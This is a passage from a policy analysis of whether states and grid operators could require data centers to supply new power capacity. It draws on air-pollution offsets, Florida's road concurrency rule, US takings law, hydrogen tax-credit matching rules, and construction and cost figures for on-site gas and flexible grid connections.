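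The offset rule is also easier to enforce than a requirement that a power plant be additional. A reduction must be permanent, measurable, legally enforceable and "surplus", meaning that no existing regulation required it. Regulators can check this from permits and regulations, without deciding whether the refinery would have cut its emissions anyway. Even closing a plant can create offsets. Shapiro and Walker report that doubts about whether reductions are real have not been prominent in these markets, unlike in markets for carbon offsets. A similar test for electricity would disqualify a power plant that another law or contract already required, but it would accept one that an investor was planning to build without the data center.

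Another difference is that the owner of the new factory can pay an existing source to cut back instead of building anything. The equivalent in electricity would be paying other customers to use less at peak times. The Illinois bill would have counted such reductions, while Ireland requires generation or storage.

If the required ratio of new supply to demand were above one to one, a data center would improve the region's supply. At 1.2 to 1, a 500 MW data center would have to bring 600 MW of accredited capacity. That would take 800 MW of combined-cycle gas plants, compared with 667 MW at one to one.

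### Florida: roads before buildings

Florida's 1985 Growth Management Act introduced "concurrency", a rule that local governments could not permit new development unless roads and other public facilities had enough capacity for it. Each local government set a minimum standard for its roads, using grades from A for free-flowing traffic to F for severe congestion. Developers usually had to study how much traffic their projects would add.

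Suppose a city required a road to operate at grade E or better, the road was at D, and a proposed shopping district would push it to F. The city could widen the road, try to move people onto buses or other transport, or deny the permit. *Rethinking the Florida Transportation Concurrency Mandate* (Chapin, Thompson and Brown, 2007), a paper for the state's planning agency, uses a similar example to show how the rule could backfire. If the city denied the permit, the developer might build at a highway interchange outside town, where the road had spare capacity.

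Chapin and colleagues also blame a lack of money. The state required adequate roads but did not provide enough funds to build them, while its population grew by about 300,000 a year. On the positive side, traffic studies became a normal part of reviewing new projects.

Researchers disagree about whether Florida's law increased sprawl. Boarnet, McLaughlin and Carruthers (2009), in *Does State Growth Management Change the Pattern of Urban Growth?*, compared 616 counties in seven southeastern states from 1982 to 1997. They found that Florida's program lowered the population density counties were moving toward but also slowed the change, and concluded that it may have produced more residential sprawl, only more slowly. Anthony (2017), in *State Growth Management and Urban Sprawl Reduction*, studied construction jobs in Florida's counties from 1977 to 2000, found that the law had shrunk the construction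 industry, and concluded that it had curbed sprawl.

Boarnet and colleagues measured sprawl more directly, using the number of people per acre of developed land. A smaller construction industry could mean less sprawl, but it could also mean developers built fewer homes and spread them farther apart. Both studies cover all of Florida's growth policy, so neither isolates the effect of the road requirement.

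In 2011 Florida made concurrency optional for roads, schools and parks. The current statute lets local governments keep the requirement or rescind it (Public.Law, *Fla. Stat. 163.3180*). The Florida Senate analysis of a companion bill described most of that bill's changes as ways to reduce state oversight of land use planning.

Requiring new generation avoids Florida's funding problem if the developer pays for the plant, but it could still move development elsewhere. If Pennsylvania's requirements drive a data center into Ohio, the data center will still add to demand in the capacity market that the two states share. A requirement that covered all of PJM would stop developers from avoiding it by moving within the region, though they could still leave the region.

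### The constitutional limits on permit conditions

The Fifth Amendment bars US governments from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Four Supreme Court decisions apply this rule to conditions on land-use permits:

- ***Nollan* (1987).** A condition must have an "essential nexus", or direct link, to the public interest that would justify refusing the permit.
- ***Dolan* (1994).** The condition must also be roughly proportional to the project's expected effects.
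- ***Koontz* (2013).** The same limits apply when the government demands money instead of land, and when it denies a permit because the applicant refuses its demand.
- ***Sheetz* (2024).** Legislatures must respect these limits too, not just the officials who decide individual applications.

The last case began when El Dorado County in California required George Sheetz to pay $23,420 for traffic improvements before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The county took the figure from a standard schedule instead of estimating how much traffic his home would add. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed for Sheetz, argued that the fee was largely meant to offset the effects of new commercial buildings.

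The US Supreme Court held that the limits applied but did not decide whether the fee met them. In July 2025, a California appeals court upheld the fee, ruling that a government can use a reasonable formula for a whole class of projects without a separate calculation for each property (Best Best & Krieger, *Court of Appeal Upholds Traffic Impact Fee Post-Sheetz*, 2025). The California Supreme Court then ordered the opinion unpublished, so California courts cannot rely on it as precedent. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to *Sheetz after Sheetz* (2026) by Hodges, Sheetz's lawyer.

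### Could a permit require a power plant?

No court appears to have applied these limits to a requirement to provide a power plant. A state could argue that the link is obvious, since a data center adds to peak demand and a new plant helps meet it. The amount is also easier to justify than a traffic fee, which depends on a guess about how many car trips a new home will generate. If a data center will draw 500 MW at the peak, the state can ask for 500 MW of accredited capacity.

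The state could also argue that it is not taking anything. In *Dolan*, the city required a store owner to give it land for a path and a public greenway. A data center developer who builds a power plant owns it and can sell the electricity. The requirement might therefore look more like a building code that requires owners to install sprinklers.

That argument is weaker if the developer must pay for a plant that someone else will own. In *Koontz*, a Florida landowner could build only if he reduced his project or paid for improvements to public land elsewhere. A developer told to fund a utility's power plant miles away could rely on that case.

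The developer could also dispute how much the rule requires of it. A customer in PJM already pays for capacity through its electricity rates, so it could pay twice unless the state gave it credit for the new plant. A data center that agrees to shut down at peak times adds little to PJM's shortage, and plant retirements also contributed to that shortage. Hodges cites *Alliance for Responsible Planning v. Taylor*, a California ruling that a county could not make new developments pay for traffic improvements beyond their own impact. By the same reasoning, a state could require a data center to cover its own demand but not the rest of the region's shortage.

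A ratio of 1.2 to 1 would therefore need its own justification, such as the reserve margin that planners hold for every customer. A requirement that some of the power be clean would need a different justification, because a gas plant can relieve a capacity shortage as well as a cleaner plant can. The state would have to link the clean-power requirement to the emissions caused by the data center's demand.

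Because *Nollan* requires a link between a permit's conditions and its purpose, the type of permit may matter most. A county that can reject a project because public services are inadequate has a reasonable basis for asking about power. The basis is much weaker for an agency that reviews stormwater runoff, because a new power plant does not reduce runoff. A one-to-one requirement, measured in accredited capacity and imposed by a body responsible for energy supply, would probably have the best chance in court.

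These four cases also concern land-use permits, whereas a grid connection is a utility service. *Koontz* left governments free to charge ordinary taxes and user fees. A state that recovers the cost of new generation through a data center's electricity rates would probably face less risk under these cases, though the rates would still have to comply with utility law.

### Why tax breaks are different

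A state has more freedom to attach a power supply condition to a tax break than to a permit. An owner has a property interest in using land, and under the permit cases the government cannot use its power over that land to demand something unrelated. Nobody has a general right to a sales tax exemption, and a state can usually repeal one for everybody. A developer who refuses the condition can still build, but pays the same tax as other businesses.

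A state may have trouble withdrawing an exemption it has already promised by contract. The Constitution also restricts state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce, so a tax break that requires in-state power might be challenged. Requiring new capacity, but allowing it anywhere that can serve the data center, would carry less risk.

### Whether the agency has the power

A condition that satisfies the Constitution can still fail if the agency imposing it lacks authority under state law. Under Blaney's April ruling, an Arizona agency must have power from the legislature to make a rule and must also follow the required procedure, which generally includes public notice and comment. Blaney struck down the area-wide groundwater tests because the agency had not followed that procedure, and he did not decide whether the statute allowed them.

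The Arizona Department of Water Resources argued that it was only applying its existing rule correctly. Judge Blaney disagreed because the department was using new criteria and applying them to every developer, which made the policy a rule whatever the department called it. An agency that starts asking every data center for a power plant under an old permitting statute could face the same objection, and so could one that uses a standard agreement, as Pennsylvania does. Courts in other states could rule differently, because each state has its own rulemaking law and an Arizona trial court's decision does not bind them.

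A utility commission, which already regulates retail service, can justify a condition on power supply more easily than an environmental department can. The legislature can remove most of the doubt about an agency's authority by writing the condition into a statute, as California did for water. A statute is especially useful if the state wants more than one-to-one replacement. The Clean Air Act itself sets offset ratios above one to one, but the Arizona Department of Water Resources lost its requirement for an extra 33 percent after challengers argued that legislators had never authorized it.

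## Hydrogen subsidies tied to new clean power

The rules for hydrogen subsidies are the closest model for requiring data centers to bring new power supply because they deal with electricity itself, unlike the rules on water, air pollution and roads. The United States and the European Union both subsidize companies that make hydrogen with clean electricity. To qualify, a producer must generally use power from new plants that run when it uses the power and can deliver it to the site.

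### How clean power purchases can raise emissions

An electrolyzer uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. EUbusiness reported a European Commission estimate that making 10 million tonnes of hydrogen would take about 500 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. If the power comes from gas plants that emit 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, making each kilogram of hydrogen emits 20 kg of carbon dioxide. The usual method, which makes hydrogen directly from natural gas, emits about 10 kg.

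A hydrogen producer can buy certificates that represent a clean power plant's output, but buying them from a dam that has run since 1960 doesn't make the dam generate more electricity. The dam's other customers still need power, and a gas or coal plant may run more to supply them. The rules therefore require new supply. Europeans call this requirement "additionality", and US regulators call it "incrementality".

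New supply can still come at the wrong time. Suppose a 100 MW electrolyzer runs day and night, using 2,400 MWh a day to make 48 tonnes of hydrogen. Its owner contracts with a new 400 MW solar farm that also generates 2,400 MWh a day, but all within 10 hours. The electrolyzer still draws 1,400 MWh from the grid during the other 14 hours. If gas plants supply that power, they emit 560 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or almost 12 kg per kilogram of hydrogen.

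The solar farm also sends 1,400 MWh of surplus power to the grid at midday. That cancels the emissions if it replaces the same amount of gas generation, but not if the grid already has more solar power than it can use or if the surplus discourages someone else from building a solar farm. Matching supply and demand every hour avoids this problem, because the producer must stop at night, use batteries or find another clean source.

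The last test is deliverability. A wind farm in a distant region can't reduce the output of gas plants near the electrolyzer if the transmission lines between the two regions are full.

### The US tax credit

The section 45V tax credit, which Congress created in 2022, pays up to $3 per kilogram of clean hydrogen for ten years, equivalent to $60 for each megawatt-hour an electrolyzer uses. Hydrogen that causes more than 4 kg of emissions per kilogram does not qualify, according to *Final regulations for the Inflation Reduction Act's Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production* (Navarrete, 2025). The full credit requires emissions below 0.45 kg per kilogram. At that limit, only about 2 percent of the electricity could come from gas plants, so the credit's value depends almost entirely on what counts as clean power.

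The Treasury Department proposed all three tests in December 2023. Many companies opposed them, according to Pillsbury's *Treasury and IRS Issue Final Regulations*. The final rule, IRS's *Credit for Production of Clean Hydrogen and Energy Credit* (2025), kept the tests but loosened them. A power plant generally counts as new if it opened, or added capacity, no more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant opened. Producers can match their supply annually through 2029 but must match it hourly from 2030, two years later than first proposed. JD Supra's *Final Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production Tax Credit Regulations Issued* notes that hydrogen plants already operating in 2030 are not exempt from the change.

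Some existing plants can also qualify. Troutman's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Clean Hydrogen Tax Credits* describes an exception for nuclear reactors that meet a past-revenue test and either sell into competitive markets or are the only reactor at their site. The reactor must also be directly connected to the hydrogen plant or have a long-term contract with it. The exception is meant for reactors that might close without the extra income, and it is limited to 200 MW per reactor. The rule also treats clean power from California and Washington as new, because those states cap their emissions.

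Once hourly matching starts, a producer can calculate emissions separately for each hour, provided the yearly average stays below 4 kg, according to VerdeXchange's *Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production Tax Credit Rules*. A producer who runs short of clean power for a few hours therefore doesn't lose most of the year's credit.

Congress shortened the program six months after the rule came out. The tax and budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 requires a hydrogen plant to start construction before 2028 to qualify, instead of before 2033. The credit still lasts ten years for each plant, so a plant that opens in January 2028 would spend two years under annual matching and eight under hourly matching.

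### The European rules

The EU set its tests in a 2023 regulation known as a delegated act. Hydrogen that passes them counts toward binding EU targets for renewable fuel and can qualify for subsidies.

| Test | US tax credit | EU delegated act |
|---|---|---|
| New supply | Power plant opened within 36 months before the hydrogen plant | Same window, but electrolyzers that start before 2028 are exempt until 2038 |
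| Matching in time | Yearly through 2029, then hourly | Monthly through 2029, then hourly |
| Location | Same grid region | Same wholesale price zone, or certain connected zones |
| Main exceptions | Some nuclear reactors; clean power from California and Washington | Grids that are already very clean; hours when power is very cheap |

The EU also generally excludes power plants that received subsidies. Hydrogen producers outside the EU must meet the same criteria if they export to it, according to RECS, a trade association for energy certificates.

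Bellona, an environmental group that supports the rules, explains the exceptions in *Evidence for an Effective RFNBO Review* (2026). Producers in a zone with more than 90 percent renewable power can skip the tests for new supply and matching in time. Producers on a grid that emits less than about 65 grams per kilowatt-hour can skip only the new-supply test. Bellona expects at least eight countries to be below that level in 2030.

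The Commission meant the later start dates to help the first companies in the market, according to PV Tech's *EU sets out two acts to define renewable hydrogen*. Now that the dates are close, the industry wants to postpone them. In March 2026, senior energy officials from Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Poland asked for changes, and on April 22 the Commission announced a targeted revision. In its *Joint Letter calling for Speedy Targeted Amendment Process of the Delegated Act* (2026), Hydrogen Europe then asked the Commission to delay the new-supply test from 2028 to at least 2035 and keep monthly matching until at least 2035. The consultancy Capstone, in *The European Commission's Hydrogen Pivot*, expected a shorter delay, to 2032 or 2033.

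Transport & Environment's *Joint Letter on RFNBO* (2026) opposed the revision, arguing that the completed rules gave investors certainty and that the Commission should not reopen them before 2028. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any change by early December 2026.

### What the models found

The most influential US study is *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States* (2023), by Ricks, Xu and Jenkins. They modeled which power plants companies in the western US would build and run through 2030 if subsidized electrolyzers joined the grid, then compared versions of the tax credit rules. Making hydrogen under annual matching caused more emissions than making it the conventional way, even when the clean power was new. Emissions were much lower when new, deliverable clean power matched the electrolyzers' use every hour, equal to those of an electrolyzer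 running only on its own clean power plant.

Hourly matching added less than $1 a kilogram to production costs, compared with no requirements. The extra cost was close to zero where producers could buy clean power that runs around the clock. Since the full credit is worth $3 a kilogram, a producer could pay for hourly matching and still keep most of the subsidy.

But even the strict rules didn't remove all indirect emissions. If good wind and solar sites are scarce, hydrogen producers can take sites that other buyers would have used. *The influence of additionality and time-matching requirements on the emissions from grid-connected hydrogen production* (2024), by Giovanniello and colleagues, shows that annual matching can look clean if a model assumes that hydrogen producers' wind and solar farms come on top of everything that others would build. It looks much worse if the producers compete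 with other buyers for the same projects. Hourly matching kept emissions below those of conventional hydrogen in both cases, according to a comparison of the studies in *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025).

Zeyen, Riepin and Brown modeled European countries in *Temporal regulation of renewable supply for electrolytic hydrogen* (2024) and found that monthly matching, a looser rule than hourly matching, could lower emissions if electrolyzers ran flexibly or if the grid already had a large share of renewable power. If electrolyzers ran constantly, monthly and annual matching both raised emissions. Hourly matching prevented that increase, but it was expensive for a constant load supplied only by wind, solar and batteries. With flexible operation or hydrogen storage, the extra cost of hourly matching over annual matching fell to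 7 or 8 percent.

Estimates of the European rules' cost vary more widely. Bellona cites two studies that put the cost of all three tests at €0.30 to €0.35 per kilogram, or 6 to 7 percent of the €5.30 production cost that developers in Spain estimated in recent subsidy auctions. The *Omnibus proposal* (2025) from eFuel Alliance, an industry group, cites research from the University of Cologne and Harvard which found that moving from monthly to hourly matching alone would raise costs by a quarter. Assumptions about flexibility may explain part of the gap. According to Bellona, the last 10 percent of matching tends to cost the most, because the producer must find clean power when it is scarcest.

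A rule that counts only a power plant's size can miss most of the problem. *From Policy to Practice* (2025), a model of European hydrogen costs, first limits the capacity of electrolyzers to the capacity of new renewable plants. That condition is too weak by itself. A 100 MW electrolyzer with 100 MW of new solar would satisfy it, although the electrolyzer could use 2,400 MWh a day while the solar farm generated 600. The model therefore adds a limit for every hour:

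electrolyzer's power use ≤ sum of (each new plant's capacity × the share of it available that hour)

If the solar farm can produce 40 percent of its rated output at 9 a.m., the electrolyzer can use at most 40 MW then.

### Why so few projects went ahead

The EU had 490 MW of electrolyzers running at the end of 2025. IWR's *EU-Wasserstoffmarkt* (2026), which summarizes a report from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, puts the total at 4,200 MW including plants under construction and those with a final investment decision. European scenarios and national plans for 2030 call for 30,000 to 58,000 MW.

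The strictest rules haven't taken effect yet, so they can't have directly stopped projects from operating. They could still discourage investment, since a plant that opens in 2027 will face hourly matching from its third or fourth year. In its July letter, the industry blames a "stifling regulatory framework" for delays. Bellona cites feedback from more than 40 project developers, who rated policy uncertainty and a lack of committed buyers as equally significant barriers.

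The price gap between conventional hydrogen and hydrogen that meets the EU rules is much larger than the estimated cost of the rules. pv magazine's *Price gap between conventional, renewable hydrogen widens in Europe* (2025) reports that conventional hydrogen cost a little over €2 per kilogram in 2025, while hydrogen that met the rules cost €7 to €10. Even at the Spanish developers' estimate of €5.30, removing the rules' estimated cost of €0.35 would leave a price of €4.95. If the rules instead added a quarter to the basic cost, removing them would lower the price to €4.24, still about twice that of conventional hydrogen.

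The projects that did go ahead suggest that buyers and subsidies matter most. Refineries account for about half of the 4,200 MW, because fuel suppliers face penalties if they miss EU targets for renewable fuel. The 15 largest projects with a final investment decision all received public money. In Portugal, the energy company Galp is replacing about a fifth of the conventional hydrogen at its Sines refinery with output from a 100 MW electrolyzer, according to Hydrogen Fuel News' *Hydrogen's Execution Gap* (2026). By contrast, the largest winner in the EU's second hydrogen subsidy auction withdrew because the pipeline to its customers was delayed.

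Future demand for hydrogen remains uncertain. Bukold (2026), in *EU RED IV*, reports that a leaked Commission paper would scale back hydrogen ambitions after 2030 because of high costs and limited supply. Damerell (2026), in *Industry calls to keep binding RFNBO hydrogen targets*, reports that 170 companies asked the Commission to keep its binding targets. Much of the industry therefore wants government to loosen its rules on power supply but keep the targets that create demand.

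In the US, the new-supply test contributed to at least one cancellation. Air Products, an industrial gas company, dropped a hydrogen plant in Massena, New York, in February 2025. It said the plant's hydropower supply had become ineligible for the tax credit and also cited slow growth in demand. The test was meant to discourage projects like this one, which would have used existing hydropower.

### What carries over to data centers

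The 36-month window gives officials a practical test of whether a power plant is new, though some plants that investors would have built anyway will still pass. The US exception for nuclear reactors could also guide rules on contracts that keep an old plant open, which the federal data center pledge does not clearly cover. Regulators could set a revenue test and a megawatt limit instead of accepting every owner's claim that a plant would otherwise have closed.

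A condition should also cover the whole site. *Relining or Replacement* (2026), which modeled US steelmaking, found that the tax credit led a steel plant to use its clean power mainly for electrolysis and rely more on the grid for its furnace and other equipment. A data center company could similarly assign its new supply to the one building a rule covers and run the site's other buildings on existing power.

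Hourly matching would be much harder for a data center than for an electrolyzer. Wind farms that average 30 percent of their rated output need 333 MW of capacity to match a steady 100 MW load over a year. In a calm hour, at 5 percent output, they produce 17 MW. An electrolyzer can cut its use to 17 MW and, according to Bellona, restart from cold in 5 to 15 minutes. A data center that keeps running must get the other 83 MW from batteries, another plant or the grid. In Zeyen and colleagues' model, hourly matching was expensive for a similarly constant load.

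But data centers can better afford the expense. At €60 per megawatt-hour, electricity accounts for €3 of the €5.30 cost of Spanish hydrogen, so a 20 percent increase in the price of power raises the hydrogen's cost by about 11 percent. A 500 MW data center paying $60 per megawatt-hour spends about $263 million a year on electricity. If it also spends $10 billion on equipment every five years, the same increase raises its combined yearly cost by only about 2 percent. So a requirement that would stop a hydrogen project might change a data center's power supply without stopping the data center from being built.

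The hydrogen tests also differ in that they are meant to limit emissions, whereas PJM's plans and most other data center rules are meant to prevent shortages and protect customers' bills. A new gas plant would fail the hydrogen tests. An electrolyzer can shut down at peak times, so its owner can meet the tests with wind and solar alone. For a data center that runs constantly, full hourly matching would also help with capacity, because its own supply would have to be running during a shortage. Annual matching doesn't ensure this, so Ireland needs a separate rule for dispatchable plants in addition to its yearly renewable requirement.

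Long grace periods would be riskier for data centers than for electrolyzers. The EU could exempt early electrolyzers with little effect on the grid because there were so few of them. If the EU's entire 490 MW of electrolyzer capacity ran constantly, it would use about 4.3 TWh a year, less than 1 percent of the 500 TWh that the Commission had planned for. Data centers in Ireland alone hold grid contracts for about four times that capacity.

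## Effects on the speed of construction and on local air

Critics of requirements to bring new power supply argue that they slow data center construction, because a power plant usually takes longer to build than the data center it serves. Supporters argue that a site with its own power can open years before the grid could serve it. Either can be right about a particular project, depending on how long the local wait for grid power is, what equipment the developer can get, and whether the rule lets the data center open without a grid connection.

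### When a condition costs time

Like Pennsylvania's slower permits, a requirement to bring a new power plant delays a data center only if it is the last thing the project is waiting for. If the plant takes five years, it delays the opening by two years when the grid connection takes three, and not at all when the connection takes seven.

The table applies this to a data center that takes two years to build, assuming the developer starts everything at once.

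| Wait for the grid | Wait for a power plant | Opens with no condition | Opens if it needs both the grid and a new plant | Opens off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 2 |
| 3 years | 5 years | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| 7 years | 1 year | Year 7 | Year 7 | Year 2 |
| 7 years | 5 years | Year 7 | Year 7 | Year 5 |

In these examples, the condition itself never makes the data center open sooner. Developers save time by going off the grid, which many already do without being required to. A condition can speed up a project directly only if the government offers something in return, such as Alberta's priority in the connection process or its temporary grid power. A condition might also help indirectly if it drives speculative projects out of the queue and shortens the wait for the others.

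### How long the equipment takes

The estimates below for data centers and the grid come from *Flexible Data Centers*. Those for large turbines come from two reports on manufacturers, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) and *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The last row shows the time between two state inspections of a data center in Vineland, New Jersey.

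| What the developer waits for | Time |
|---|---|
| Data center and a standard power line to it | 2 years |
| Large gas turbine from Siemens | 3 years or more |
| Large gas turbine from GE Vernova, reserved in July 2026 | About 5 years (delivery in 2031) |
| New power plant that must go through PJM's connection queue | About 5 years |
| Major upgrade to the transmission grid | 5–7 years |
| New transmission line | 7–10 years |
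| 62 trailer-size gas generators | Less than 8 months |

After a turbine is delivered, workers still have to install and test it before the plant can open. Lawson and colleagues' estimate to Congress of one to three years for a gas plant therefore looks optimistic for a developer who orders a large turbine now.

*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production and that Italy's Ansaldo Energia is selling in the US again. But a condition that covered a whole region would also add to the demand for turbines. One developer may be able to meet such a condition quickly, but dozens would have to compete for the same turbines. Covering the 30,000 MW of data center growth in PJM's forecast with combined-cycle gas plants would take 40,000 MW of rated output, equal to about a third of GE Vernova's backlog.

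Developers who can't wait use smaller machines. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes gas generators mounted on semitrucks and turbines originally designed for aircraft or cruise ships. Others may use fuel cells. Bloom Energy, which makes them, promised in 2025 to supply an entire Oracle data center within 90 days, though such a promise doesn't cover the time a site may need for permits and a gas connection. Batteries can help a data center through a short grid shortage, but they don't generate power, so they can't run an off-grid site by themselves.

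Gas equipment also needs a pipeline with room for more gas, which may partly explain where developers choose to build. Five states have 83 percent of proposed on-site capacity, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, and the leading states tend to be near major gas fields and have rules that favor fast development. If a state with little spare pipeline capacity adopted a condition, few developers might be able to meet it with gas.

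### How much on-site power developers are building

Early in 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 US data centers, with a combined capacity of 56,000 MW, that planned to build their own power supply. They made up about 30 percent of all planned data center capacity. A later edition counted 59 data centers planning about 90,000 MW of generation.

Much less on-site generation will probably open this decade than Thomas counted. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, describes a forecast by the research firm Enverus that on-site plants will serve 22,500 MW of new US data center demand from 2026 to 2030. That would be about 36 percent of the capacity added, but only a quarter of Thomas's count. Bloomberg Government reported that around 7,500 MW of on-site gas generation was under construction in March 2026.

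On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it still needs permits, equipment and fuel, any of which can delay a project. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* estimates that 13,000 MW of on-site capacity will be running by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, but as little as 5,000 MW if many run into problems.

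### Memphis, Abilene and Ridgeline

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, went from an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, to a working data center in 122 days in 2024, by its own account. The local utility could supply only a small part of the power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, had counted 35 of them, with about 420 MW of capacity. In July 2025, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW. xAI also expanded across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where it sought a permit for 41 turbines with a capacity of about 1,200 MW.

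Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves Oracle and OpenAI, relies more on the grid. Crusoe started building in June 2024, and the first buildings were running by September 2025. It planned for 1,200 MW of demand and a gas plant of about 360 MW, which could cover at most 30 percent of that demand. CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026) nonetheless reported that Stargate, the partnership behind the campus, would probably generate much of its own power in Abilene and elsewhere. Abilene is outside PJM, but under PJM's latest rating for combustion turbines, the gas plant would count for 212 MW. With that rating, a one-to-one matching rule would require Crusoe to find almost 1,000 MW more.

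The Ridgeline project in Tucker County, West Virginia, is at a much earlier stage. NPR's *Plans for a data center threaten scenic wilderness and dark skies* (2026) reports that the developer, Fundamental Data, plans to start with a 785 MW natural gas plant with diesel backup. The site would initially cover 291 acres of a former coal mine and could grow to 10,000 acres. *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia* (Patel, 2026) puts the full complex at 5,000 MW and reports that state regulators settled a dispute in August over the company's control of the site.

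Residents worry about air and water pollution, and about light from the complex in an area that draws amateur astronomers. According to NPR, generating power on the site may ease concerns about electricity rates but does not address these other concerns. The plant has a construction air permit, but it is unclear who would use the power. The application doesn't specify a user or describe any data center operations, according to *West Virginia Permit Covers Turbine Plant, Not Data Center Operations* in EconoTimes, a news site and so a weaker source than the permit itself. A plant with no customer might never open, or might sell its power to a buyer other than a data center.

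No rule requiring new power supply forced these three developers to plan gas plants. xAI's experience supports the claim that on-site power saves time. Abilene suggests that a very large campus can also open quickly on mostly grid power if the developer chooses a location where the grid has spare capacity.

### Connecting early in exchange for flexibility

A data center may be able to connect to the grid early if it brings some capacity of its own and draws less power from the grid during the few hours when the grid is short of capacity. *Flexible Data Centers* (December 2025), a study by the energy software companies Camus and encoord with Princeton University's ZERO Lab, tested this compromise between waiting for a grid connection and going off-grid.

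They picked six possible sites in the territory of one PJM utility and modeled a 500 MW data center at each, one at a time:

1. encoord used the utility's own grid data to simulate every hour of a year, including what would happen if equipment failed, and found the hours when the lines could not carry the full 500 MW.
2. Camus calculated the cheapest mix of batteries, gas generators, solar panels and postponed computing that would cover those hours.
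3. The Princeton team modeled which plants PJM would need by 2030, and what they would cost, with and without this flexibility.

Two of the six sites could take the full 500 MW all year, and the other four could take it for all but a few hours.

| Site | Power the lines can always deliver | Hours short per year | Largest shortfall | Longest shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
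| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |

Region-wide generation shortages would add about 32 hours a year, so a constrained site would need its own resources for roughly 40 to 70 hours in total, less than 1 percent of the year. In return, it could run at full power after about two years instead of five to seven.

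Hare shows how the site could cover its worst shortage, 2,299 MWh over 16 hours. Its batteries would hold about 600 MWh, and 50 MW of gas generators would produce another 800 MWh. The data center would cover the remaining 900 MWh by postponing some of its computing, which the researchers assumed it could do for up to a quarter of its load.

The data center must also bring accredited capacity for the part of its demand that the grid guarantees. At Koala, that part is 326 MW. In the study, solar farms, wind farms and virtual power plants (groups of home batteries and other small devices that run as one plant) provide 158 MW of the capacity, and on-site gas generators provide the other 168 MW.

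The capacity from outside the site may be the weakest part of the plan. Solar counts for so little capacity in PJM that supplying 118 of the 158 MW would take 2,000 MW of solar farms for a single data center, ready in about two years. PJM forecasts 24,000 MW of new data centers, equal to 48 sites of this size, which would need 96,000 MW of solar. But many PJM projects that already have connection agreements are stuck waiting for permits and equipment. Developers who couldn't get the solar would need more gas generators or batteries.

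The researchers modeled one site at a time, which also leaves out what happens when several flexible data centers share the same lines. They list this as a question for later work. Google paid for the research and reviewed it before publication, and both software companies sell products for this kind of connection.

A developer in PJM could not have used the plan when it came out. St. John explains in *PJM needs flexible data centers. Here's a blueprint* that this was because the plan depends on "conditional firm" service, which guarantees only part of a customer's power and which PJM didn't offer. In a December 2025 order on plants that share a connection point with a data center, FERC told PJM to create a similar service.

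Choosing better sites could also save time without new plants. The power available at the six sites varied widely, although all were within about 125 miles of each other. Developers usually can't see such differences before they apply. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a proposal to stop letting developers choose a site first and then wait years to learn whether the grid can serve it.

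### What a month of delay costs

*Flexible Data Centers* estimates that a data center earns $4 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt each year and keeps 45 percent of it after running costs, including power. At the midpoint of $8 million, a 1,000 MW site brings in $667 million a month and keeps $300 million of it.

The table also shows how much extra the site could pay for electricity that month and still do as well financially as if it had not opened. The calculation is based on the site using an average of 80 percent of its capacity, or 584,000 MWh a month.

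| Yearly revenue per MW | Monthly revenue, 1,000 MW site | Monthly earnings after running costs | Extra it could pay per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $333 million | $150 million | $257 |
| $8 million | $667 million | $300 million | $514 |
| $12 million | $1 billion | $450 million | $771 |

Ordinary power might cost $60 per MWh, so at the midpoint a developer could pay more than nine times that while it waits for a grid connection. At the price of Alberta's Greenlight plant, 16 months of these earnings would pay for a gas plant that could power the whole site.

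AI data centers may be at the upper end of the range. Dietrich (2026), in *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging*, cites a Cleanview estimate of $10 billion to $12 billion a year per 1,000 MW.

These figures probably overstate the loss in some cases. The 45 percent margin comes from companies that rent out data center space, and it leaves out the cost of the building and equipment. A developer who expects a delay can also postpone buying servers, so some of the earnings come later instead of disappearing. If the servers are already in place, the delay causes a real loss because they lose value whether or not they have power. For example, if a 1,000 MW site had $20 billion of servers that last five years, they would lose about $333 million of their value each month.

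Even the lowest estimate, $150 million a month, suggests that developers will pay a lot to avoid waiting. This supports charging them for new capacity instead of making them wait for a plant, as does California's experience with water.

### Why the fastest power is often the dirtiest

The same calculation explains why a developer will run inefficient generators. Small turbines and engines generally burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than a large combined-cycle plant. Temporary units may also lack the catalytic equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma. Unlike a backup generator, a generator that is a data center's main supply runs all day.

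If a developer ran 100 MW of small turbines around the clock, and they emitted 0.9 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 394 tons a year. Catalytic equipment that removes 90 percent would reduce this to 39 tons. A combined-cycle plant with the same equipment would burn about a third less fuel and emit around 26 tons, but it may take years longer to come online.

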